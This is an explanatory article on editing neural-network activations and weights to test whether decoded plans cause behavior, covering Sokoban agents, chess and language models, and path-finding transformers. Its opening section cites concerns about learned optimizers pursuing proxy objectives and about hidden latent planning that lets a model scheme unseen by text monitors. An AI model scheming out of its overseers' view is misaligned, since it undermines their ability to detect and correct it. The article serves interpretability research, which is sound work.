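# Editing plan representations in neural networks to test whether they cause behavior

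## What is an internal plan, and why is reading it not enough?

Neural networks that play games or write text produce one move or word at a time, but some also contain information about what they will do several steps later. Researchers have found such information in agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, in a chess engine, and in language models that complete rhyming couplets. A network can contain this information without using it, so some experiments now test for use directly. They change the information while the network runs and check whether its later behavior changes to match the altered plan.

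The simplest case comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an artificial player, or agent, that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps and then solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen before. For some tests, they built levels by hand, placing three boxes next to their targets and giving the fourth both a short and a long route to its target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

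Suppose the network is about to make the first push. It may already represent the whole route, and that representation may produce the push. Or it may have many rules such as "if the box is here, a wall is there, and the target is to the right, push right", and the route is only the result of applying them one after another. Both accounts predict the same pushes.

Watching the agent play more games is of limited help in showing that it plans. The agent solves additional levels when experimenters force it to stand still for a few steps at the start, as if it were using the time to think. Bush and colleagues treat this as only suggestive evidence of planning, because another mechanism could produce the same benefit.

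*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a more general version of the point. It calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system does this depends on its internal structure, so we can't tell from its behavior alone. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. The paper warns that training might produce a network that runs its own planning algorithm, toward an objective that matches the intended one only in the training situations. For example, an agent that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red might head for red objects instead when the doors are blue. The argument was conceptual, and the paper said that the conditions under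 which training produces such networks were very poorly understood.

A second reason to look inside a language model is that, although it can write out its reasoning, it may also plan without writing anything down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that such planning could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text. Ma and Rui (2026) note in *Where's the Plan?* that behavioral tests may systematically underestimate this planning.

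### What there is to read inside a network

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers these layers compute for a particular input are called activations. Activations change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector of activations for each token. This vector, the residual stream, runs through all the layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each layer does this at every token position:

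new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. Each position assigns weights to other positions and takes in a weighted mix of what they hold. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms each position separately. Because information about different tokens sits in different places, an experimenter can overwrite the stream at one token and one layer and leave the rest alone. Tokens don't have to be words. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a network in which each of the board's 64 squares serves as a token, so researchers can examine what the network stores on a given square.

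The Sokoban agent has a different design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, which means that it carries a block of activations, called its hidden state, from one moment to the next and keeps updating it. Bush and colleagues' agent has three layers and updates each of them three times per move. Each layer's hidden state holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board, so it has the same layout as the puzzle.

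To find out what activations contain, researchers usually train a linear probe, a very simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations without changing the network. For each possible answer k, the probe has a vector of weights wₖ. It multiplies the activations g by those weights, adds up the results to get a score, wₖ · g, and picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off that square later in the game and, if so, in which direction the next push would go. With five possible answers (up, down, left, right, never) and 32 activations per square, the probe has only 160 weights. A probe this small can hardly work out a solution to the level by itself. As a check, they also trained probes on the raw board, and these did far worse. The predicted directions, drawn as arrows on the board,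 usually join up into routes from boxes to targets.

### Plans, look-ahead and heuristics

Those arrows are a plan by Bush and colleagues' definition, a sequence of potential future actions. A network need not store such a sequence as a list. The researchers also tested for a list, using probes to predict the agent's actions one to ten steps ahead. These probes took the entire board's activations as input and had 64 times as many weights, yet they only slightly outperformed the raw-board baseline. This agent's plan is organized more by location on the board than by time step.

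Behavior that looks planned may instead come from a heuristic, a rule that goes directly from features of the present situation to an action without representing what comes afterwards. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork in chess, where a knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good moves, and a network could learn to play them from their geometry, without representing the capture that follows. Look-ahead means that a representation of future steps helps select the present one. A network can look ahead even if it represents only one line of play.

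Planning, for Bush and colleagues, takes more than that. An agent plans if it

1. forms plans,
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
3. is influenced by them when it acts.

This stays close to older usage. Classical AI treats planning as the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and the neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel define it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced the Sokoban agent, usually also require an explicit model of the environment that the agent can consult. The DRC has no such component, so Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way. This makes evaluation hard to pin down, because nobody can identify the part of the network that performs it. Their evidence for evaluation is qualitative. In some levels, the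 decoded arrows first mark an appealing route that turns out to be blocked, then shift to a longer one.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, who cite the worry about learned optimizers as a reason for their work, set a narrower and more testable standard. They ask whether a plan is *causally represented*. Let zₜ be the network's activations now, sₖ a possible later state of the game, and aₖ the action the agent takes there. Two things must hold for some simple model m, such as a linear probe:

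- **Prediction.** The model extracts the plan from the present activations with sufficient accuracy, so that on average aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ).
- **Causality.** When an experimenter modifies zₜ, the relation survives. The agent now does what m reads from the modified activations.

In the two-route level, the probe might read "right" on the square where the box stands. The experimenter alters the activations until the probe reads "down" and lets the game continue. If the plan representation causes the agent's behavior, the box should go down. An edit that merely makes the agent play badly does not count, because the box has to move in the direction the probe now reads.

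This definition does not include evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues use a separate term, search, for comparing competing plans. A network can therefore hold a causally represented plan and act on it without comparing it with any other plan, but this would not be planning as Bush and colleagues characterize it.

### Why decoding falls short

Some researchers accept prediction alone as evidence of planning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes on language models' activations at the end of a prompt, before the response began. The probes predicted properties of the whole response well above baseline, including its length, the number of reasoning steps in a math solution and the animal that would appear in a story. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan their responses. *ParaScopes* (2025) uses a similar standard, counting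 a model as planning a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded before the model writes it. The paper explicitly treats this as a working test that leaves aside whether models plan in any human-like sense.

Being able to decode a model's future tokens is too weak a standard for planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could likely predict many of its future tokens because the sequence is predictable, even though the task requires no planning. Their definition therefore requires a representation to cause the later word to appear and to shape the words leading up to it.

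Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the animal test with an edit added. They gave several models the opening sentences of 1,000 short children's stories, asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals. In Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, a probe on the last token of the prompt identified the coming animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds; 1 is perfect.) They then replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the decoded information determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other one. In every model they tested, this happened in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal usually stayed.

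The edit left the earlier tokens of the prompt unchanged, so a choice of animal could already have been present there. But the result is strong evidence that what the probe read at the end of the prompt did not determine the choice.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that networks can encode information that doesn't help with their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still told past from present with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well as on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word vectors that the networks started with, which had been trained on other text. In networks that started with random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between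 60 and 63%, still above chance. In synthetic tasks, probes detected a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

Better probing removes some of these doubts. A powerful probe may compute an answer that the network never represents, so experimenters can train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. But Barez and colleagues stress that even a clean result shows only that the information is present. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise describes the distinction between available and causally used information as well established. Ma and Rui use the term "planning-compatible representation" when a probe can read the coming rhyme unusually well, and call a location a "causally active planning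 site" only if replacing the activations there redirects the rhyme. In most of the models they tested, the end of a couplet's first line is not a causally active planning site, even in large models where a probe can read the rhyme there.

Editing information that a probe can read from a network does not always change the network's behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues trained two probes on the same network, one to read the direction in which boxes would move from each square and the other to read the direction in which the agent would move. The box probe reached an F1 score of 86 out of 100 and the agent probe 72, so both seem to read parts of a plan. When they edited the activations to change what each probe read, the agent's behavior followed the edit in 49% of cases for the box directions and 7% for the agent directions.

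Even the 7% is ambiguous. The agent may make little use of that information, or the edit may have been too crude to change it, because it altered only one square and left contradictory information on all the others. Bush and colleagues used a different edit and levels built for the purpose, and they steered their agent far more reliably by editing its representation of its own planned movements.

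## How is a plan inside a network edited?

Putting a different plan into a network tests whether the representation is sufficient to produce the new behavior, while removing or damaging a plan tests whether it is necessary for the old behavior. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. For example, if a network has two copies of a plan and either can guide its actions, removing one may not change its behavior.

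### Adding a direction

The simplest edit reuses the weights w with which a probe scores one of its possible answers. To make their Sokoban agent represent that answer on one square of the board, Bush and colleagues add the weights to that square's activations h:

h′ = h + w

This raises the answer's score by w · w, the squared length of w.

Rerouting the agent takes several of these additions. In levels with a short and a long route, Bush and colleagues add the vector for "never" to every square on the short route, and the vector for the desired direction to the square where the long route begins. They repeat the "never" additions at every step of the game, but add the direction vector only until the agent steps onto that square or pushes the box off it. The agent has to find the rest of the long route without help. They edit one layer at a time and count a success only if the agent solves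 the level by the long route.

Repeating the edit matters because the network keeps updating its activations as it processes the board. When Taufeeque and colleagues used edits to hold their agent to a poor plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

Adding w always raises the score by the same amount, whether the score was already high or far too low. Taufeeque and colleagues instead make the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen target α. With p for the probe's weights, the edit is

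h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ||p||²

The term α − h · p is how far the score falls short of the target. If the score has already reached or passed the target, the maximum is zero and the activations don't change. The change is along p because moving at right angles to p would not affect the score.

Suppose there are only two activations, h = (1, 2), with p = (3, 4) and α = 30. The score starts at 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, which is 19 short. The squared length of p is 9 + 16 = 25, so the edit adds 19/25 = 0.76 of p:

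h′ = (1 + 2.28, 2 + 3.04) = (3.28, 5.04)

The new score is 9.84 + 20.16 = 30, and the activations have moved a distance of 3.8. Raising only the second activation, to 6.75, would also give 30 but would move the activations a longer distance of 4.75.

Simply adding p would give (4, 6) and a score of 36, which overshoots the target of 30. If the score started at −40, adding p would raise it only to −15, while the targeted edit would still bring it to 30.

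A high score for one direction may not be enough if another direction also scores highly. So to write "up" on a square, for example, Taufeeque and colleagues raise the score for "up" to α and set the scores for "down", "left", "right" and "no visit" to 0.

An edit that is too weak leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, and one that is too strong can make it act at random. Bush and colleagues multiplied their vectors by a range of factors and found that the edits succeeded less often at both ends of the range. Editing more squares along the long route helped when the edits were weak and hurt when they were strong, probably because the combined change pushed the activations outside the range the network had learned to handle. A failed edit at a single strength is therefore poor evidence that the network does not use the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a range of targets and reported results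 for the best one, which was 30 for the probe that read box directions and 10 for the probe that read agent directions.

Adding a direction to a network's activations mainly tests whether that direction is sufficient to produce the behavior. Bush and colleagues' full edit also suppresses the old route with "never" vectors, so it is not purely a test of sufficiency.

### Copying activations from another run

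Activation patching needs no probe. The experimenter copies activations that the network produced on a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
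3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.

If the third run produces "Paris", the copied activations contained enough information to restore the original answer. Experimenters usually repeat the third run for many layers and token positions to find where this happens. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, uses the same three runs.

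Patching can go in either direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one *denoising*. It tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one is *noising*, which tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain the behavior.

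Denoising and noising can give different results. Suppose component C produces the right output only if components A and B both carry the right information. Noising A alone breaks the output, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising A restores the output, and noising A has no effect because B is still intact. A plan that a network stores redundantly, in several layers or on several squares, could behave like this second case.

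A successful denoising patch can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its saved value already contains the result of the earlier steps. Similarly, a patch late in a network may copy a decision without copying the plan that led to it.

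*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of this in the Sokoban agent. It identifies four channels, one per direction, that carry only the agent's next move. (Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board.) Editing these channels changed the agent's move in 99.7% of cases, but this result provides no evidence about later moves.

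The corrupted input determines what a patching experiment tests, because patching can only detect differences between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian translation helps locate where the model represents the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" helps locate where it represents the landmark. Neither experiment would find a component that responds the same way to the original and corrupted prompts.

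To study a plan, the experimenter needs a second input that changes the right plan and as little else as possible. Jenner and colleagues use pairs of chess positions that differ by a small change, such as one added or removed piece. The change alters the best move but should mostly not affect simple heuristics. They select these changes automatically, with the help of a weaker network. They patch activations from the corrupted position into the clean one, a single square and layer at a time, to test whether the original activations are necessary for the network's behavior. If the two positions were very different, most activations would differ, and the experimenter would learn little about look-ahead in particular.

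Some earlier researchers corrupted the input by adding random noise to the vectors for its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words. When they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts, the peak effect was two to five times larger with noise. On another task, in GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different attention heads as important. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike any it was trained on, and they recommend swapping words.

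Most patching experiments change one place at a time, which leaves open whether the effects of two places simply add up. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a direct test. Let Y(u, v) be the output when the experimenter sets one place to u and another to v, with 0 meaning its original value. Then compute

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

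If the two effects are additive, T is zero. In the example where C needs both A and B, restoring either one gives an output of 0 and restoring both gives 1, so T = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. To measure Y(u, 0), the experimenter needs an extra edit that holds the second place at its original value, because changing the first would normally change the second as well.

Kadu and colleagues tried this on a well-studied group of attention heads in GPT-2 small. They measured how much a later head contributed to the output, then changed an earlier head and measured again. In the median run, the contribution changed by an average of only 2.62% of its typical size, though the largest change in a run was typically about 17%. The changes could easily be larger for a plan spread over several squares, since one edited step may contradict the unedited steps next to it.

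### Removing activations

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets its activations to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. They prefer patching to both, because it changes only what differs between two chosen inputs, while ablation destroys all the information a component carries.

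Ablation tests whether a representation is necessary, but the result can be too general to be useful. In the path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues intervened at the start of every move, replacing the agent's hidden state with its average, and the agent then solved no levels. The network can't work without its hidden state, but this would be true whether or not that state contained a plan.

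They also tried a narrower ablation, aimed at the network's memory. They had classified 59 of the agent's 96 channels as path channels, which mark the squares from which a box or the agent will later move in particular directions. They set the previous values of these channels to zero, then let the network recompute them from its current input and its other channels. This removed stored plans but kept what the network could compute immediately. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. A large gap remained when they matched the number of channels, since ablating a random 37 path channels still produced a fall of 41.3%.

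An experimenter can also ablate a single connection between two places. In the chess network, each attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set one of these weights to zero in a particular head, which stopped that head from moving information from the square where the third move would land to the square where the first move would land. The edit doesn't change the information on the third move's square, and other heads can still use it. If the network plays worse after the edit, it was relying on that connection.

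Ablation can understate how much a network normally uses a component, because other components sometimes compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

### Editing transcoder features

Activations in a language model usually mix many concepts, so it can be hard to change one planned word without changing other things. Researchers use transcoders to separate the concepts. A transcoder is a substitute for one of the model's MLPs. As Hanna and Ameisen describe it, the transcoder takes the MLP's input h and computes a long list of features z, then uses them to predict the MLP's output:

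z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the matrices W and the vectors b while the model stays fixed. The transcoder learns to match the real MLP's output while keeping most features at zero on any input, typically through a penalty on active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then respond to a single concept, such as accountants. They interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

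Each feature has a column in W_dec, a direction d that it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Changing the activation from z to z′ therefore changes the predicted output by (z′ − z)d. This edit also adds a direction, but one taken from a transcoder instead of a probe.

Hanna and Ameisen used the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". When a model correctly produced "an", they set the features for the planned word to zero to test whether they were necessary. When a model failed to produce "an", they multiplied the features by five to test whether a stronger plan was enough to correct the article. To replace the plan, an experimenter would suppress the "accountant" feature and activate one for another word, such as "lawyer". If the plan controls the article, "an" should change to "a".

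The experimenter must also decide whether to let other features change in response to the edit. Normally they can change, so the "accountant" feature can activate features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen also ran a version in which they froze all other features at their original values, leaving only the direct effect of the edited features. This let them test whether the edited features promoted the article directly or through other features.

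Transcoders can miss part of the computation. A transcoder's output only approximates that of the MLP it replaces, and a concept without a clear feature may go unnoticed. Transcoders also replace only MLPs. When Hanna and Ameisen trace how features affect one another, they treat the model's attention patterns and the rescaling of its activations as fixed. If a plan worked mainly by redirecting attention, their map of the features could miss that effect.

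### Editing weights

The edits described so far change activations during a particular run. Editing weights changes the network itself, so the edit applies at every step and for every input. Researchers can therefore use weight edits to test how a network constructs a plan, as well as what the plan contains.

The Sokoban agent updates each square using small grids of weights, called kernels, that bring in information from the squares around it. In the path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that make directions suppress each other, so a strong "down" on a square weakens "right" and vice versa. They built a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they set the kernels between "down" and "right" to zero, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that the kernels were necessary for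 choosing between the routes, although the demonstration used only one level.

Taufeeque and colleagues also strengthened kernels. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on a 40-by-40 level its plans faded before they connected the box to the target. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by a modest factor kept the plan active over longer distances, and the agent solved the level. They give the factor as 1.4 in the main text but as 1.2 in the appendix that describes the experiment. The appendix figure is probably correct, because they also show there that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop on this level and the other activations became chaotic. The strength of an edit therefore matters for weights much as it does for activations, and the useful range here was narrow.

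### Measuring the effect

For an agent, the most direct measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the edit was meant to make it do. Bush and colleagues count each level as a trial, so their agent succeeds only if it follows the intended route to the end. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) count each edit as a trial and check whether the box or agent then moves in the direction they wrote in. They call the share of successful edits the average causal effect, a term that generally means the expected difference in an outcome with and without an intervention.

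The scoring rule can greatly change the success rate. The 49% reported earlier for box directions is an average over edits, some of which would push a box into a position that makes the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues also calculated a best-case rate of 82.5%, which counts a success if the agent follows any of the three alternative directions without making the level unsolvable. This rate is less affected when the agent doesn't follow obviously bad moves, but it also gives the edit up to three chances to work.

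A success rate records only whether behavior changed, so it misses smaller effects. For networks that assign probabilities to moves or words, researchers can measure the change in probability. In Zhang and Nanda's notation, the effect of a patch on the answer r is

P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)

Probabilities are easy to understand, but equal changes inside the network can change them by very different amounts. The network gives each possible output a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the output's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

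Jenner and colleagues therefore use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. Patching the square where the third move would land, in the tenth layer, lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average. Starting from 50%, this gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. The same reduction takes 99% only to about 94%. In both cases the odds fall by a factor of about 6.5, but the probability falls by 37 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second.

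Language-model researchers often use the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a specific wrong one. Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 means no recovery from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the effect is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most, partly because it ignores changes that affect both answers equally. But it can also rise when a patch only damages the model. In the corrupted run, the model usually favors the wrong answer strongly, so damage may lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. They therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately.

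A log-odds reduction has a similar weakness, because any damage to the network can make the correct move less likely. To show that an edit replaced one plan with another, the experimenter must also measure whether the moves or words of the new plan become more likely.

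## What do edits show in small networks trained to find paths?

To tell whether an edit has replaced one plan with another, an experimenter must know what the new plan would make the network do. This is hard to predict for a language model, which could continue a text in many reasonable ways. It is much easier for a small network trained on an artificial puzzle, such as finding a path through a tree or a maze. The experimenter generates every puzzle and so knows the right path, and only a few algorithms could plausibly find it. The experimenter can then use a hypothesis about the network's algorithm to predict what each edit should do, including which node the network will output next.

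### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, gave an early and unusually complete account of such a network. Their transformer has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. Each puzzle is a binary tree with 16 nodes, in which every node except the root has one parent and every node has at most two children. The prompt lists the edges as parent-child pairs, then names a goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and the root. The network must write out the path from the root to the goal.

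After training on 150,000 trees, the network wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The paper's formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees, so the network can't have memorized the answers.

At the root, the network may have to choose between two children without any sign of which one leads to the goal. Starting from the goal is easier, because each node has only one parent. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network starts at the goal and moves up the tree one level per layer, a method called backward chaining.

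Take a smaller tree with eight nodes. The root R has children A and B. A has children C and D. B has one child, E, whose children are F and H. If the goal is F, the network should proceed as follows:

1. The first layer copies each parent to the position of its child in the prompt. F's position now contains the edge E→F, E's position contains B→E, and B's position contains R→B. The same layer copies the goal, F, to the last position, where the network makes its prediction.
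2. The second layer finds the edge that ends in F and copies its parent, E, to the last position.
3. The third layer finds the edge that ends in E and copies B.
4. The fourth layer finds the edge that ends in B and copies R.

The last position now holds the chain R, B, E, F. The path so far contains only R, so the network writes B next. It then climbs from F again at the new last position and writes E. Five of the six layers can climb, so this method works for goals up to five edges away.

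Probe results are consistent with this account. A linear probe on a child node's position could hardly identify the edge before the first layer (F1 of 0.11) but identified it perfectly after that layer (F1 of 1.00).

The main causal evidence comes from causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should mean the same thing if the hypothesis is right. In the example, the third layer should write B and nothing else of importance. Now take a second tree with different edges and a different goal, but with B again two edges above the goal. The third layer's output in that tree should serve just as well in the first. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for each head and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

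recovered performance = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and L_random is the loss of a network that guesses evenly among all its tokens. For paths of up to five edges, the network recovered close to 100%. Small differences in this score matter because random guessing among 35 tokens gives a high loss, ln 35 ≈ 3.56. A score of 90% would therefore allow a loss of about 0.36, which corresponds to giving the right node a probability of only 70%.

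Scrubbing shows that these heads' outputs depend on little besides the node specified in the hypothesis. But a successful swap leaves the behavior unchanged, so it doesn't show the network following a different path. To test for that, one could swap in the third layer's output from a tree where A is two edges above the goal. The fourth layer should then find R→A, and the network should output A instead of B. Brinkmann and colleagues don't report such a test.

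When the goal is more than five edges away, the network has too few layers to climb all the way from the goal to the root. It therefore also climbs from other nodes at the same time, using positions it no longer needs for anything else, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. They come before the goal in the prompt, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the network computes these stretches of path without information about the goal, and some may not be useful. If the last position has climbed from the goal to some node X, and a register token has climbed from X to a node near the root, the network can join the two stretches at X.

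To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register tokens' activations after the fourth layer with those from another tree. The edit had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and almost none at five. Beyond five edges, it clearly lowered the score of the right node relative to a wrong one. This is good evidence that the network needs the stored stretches, because the edit interfered only on the paths where they should matter if the hypothesis is correct.

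The damage was incomplete, and Brinkmann and colleagues attribute part of the remaining performance to a heuristic in the last two layers. This heuristic raises the scores of the current node's children unless they are leaves. In the small tree, it would not help at R, because neither A nor B is a leaf. It works better on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for side branches. The evidence for the heuristic comes from probes and from reading the weights, not from an edit that removes it.

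So this network looks ahead, representing nodes several steps before it outputs them. It does not have to search to do this, because each node has a single parent and climbing from the goal can produce only one complete route. The result comes from one network, and the analysis covered only prompts that listed edges from the leaves up, although the training prompts listed them in random order.

### Other ways to find a path

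Finding a path requires search when a node can have several parents as well as several children. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on graphs of this kind. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next node on a path between them. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on these did badly when the goal was farther. A six-layer network trained on an even mix of distances was nearly perfect.

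Saparov and colleagues propose that this network works on all nodes in parallel. Each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that overlap. In a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 9, node 1's set includes node 2 after one layer. The second layer adds node 2's set, which extends the reach to node 3, and the third and fourth layers extend it to nodes 5 and 9. The reach can double with every layer, whereas the last position in Brinkmann and colleagues' network gains one edge per layer.

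For each of 2,000 inputs, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time, to zero or to a large value, and kept those that affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to find what information each of these attention operations used. In almost all cases the operations formed an unbroken series of merges from start to goal, while the same analysis found no such series in an untrained network. The edits give causal evidence about which operations the answer depends on, but they don't test whether writing a false entry into a node's set, such as one marking the goal as reachable through the wrong neighbor, would send the network to that neighbor. Saparov and colleagues also allow that other algorithms or heuristics may operate alongside the merging.

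Evidence from star graphs is weaker on this point. A star graph has several equally long branches running out from a center, and the network must name the first node on the branch that ends in the target. The nodes next to the center don't reveal which branch is correct, so a network that does better than guessing must have connected the target to the center somehow. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained networks on one branch length at a time and gave them no help with intermediate steps. A small transformer learned to solve graphs with branches three steps long, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which they could only prompt with examples, reached seven without writing out its reasoning.

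These limits concern what a network discovers in training more than what it can carry out. Training GPT-4o directly on six-step branches failed, but after training on five-step branches, it still beat guessing on branches of eight or nine steps (the paper's summaries differ on which). Saparov and colleagues' mix of short and long distances probably made discovery easier, since a network could learn the short cases first.

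Xu and colleagues infer that their small transformer works backward from the target. When it solved graphs with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the edges of the correct branch, and when it failed, its attention was spread roughly evenly. This evidence is correlational, because they did not change the attention to see whether the answer changed. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) also finds that networks trained to predict several tokens at a time work backward on star graphs. Its evidence is a mathematical analysis of a simplified transformer and attention patterns in larger ones.

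A theoretical sequel, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), proves that training can lead a one-layer transformer to find paths in trees from goal to root and, in two stages, from root to goal. But the transformer writes out its intermediate steps as text, so the proof doesn't cover plans that stay inside the network.

A network can even produce long, correct paths without representing them in advance. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on many paths through one fixed graph, so that the graph became part of the weights. Their analysis of a simplified one-layer transformer gives each possible next node k the score

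score(k) = W_M(current node, k) + W_V(target, k)

Training makes the first term high if k follows the current node in some training path, and the second high if some training path to the target passes through k. At each step, the network picks a node that scores well on both. It never needs to represent the nodes in between.

This scheme can miss routes that combine segments from different training paths. Suppose one training path passes through b to c and another passes through c to t, but no training path to t passes through b. Then b leads to t, but the network has no record of it. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy usually dropped sharply on test pairs that required joining segments, even with six layers. They also found both tables in the weights of trained one-layer transformers. These findings are correlational evidence about the mechanism, because they read the weights without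 editing them. The formula makes a causal test easy to design. Raising W_V(t, k) for a neighbor k that leads nowhere should make the network move to k.

### Changing the map or the goal

Some experiments do make a network take a predicted new path, but by changing the information it uses to work out the path. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited a network's internal map. They trained transformers on mazes written as text, with a list of connections between neighboring cells, then a start, a target and the shortest path. The two models they examined, nicknamed Stan and Terry, have about 19 million parameters each and solve 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The two models differ mainly in how they encode token order.

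A semicolon follows each connection in the list, and attention heads in the first layer gather information about the two connected cells at that semicolon. Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to isolate single connections. It works like a transcoder but reconstructs its input activations instead of imitating an MLP. Terry has one feature for each connection. Stan represents each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one that is active for all connections.

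Spies and colleagues then switched single connections on or off. To add a connection, they set its feature to a high value at every semicolon, and to remove one, they set the feature to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the network's path fit the altered maze. Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals never did.

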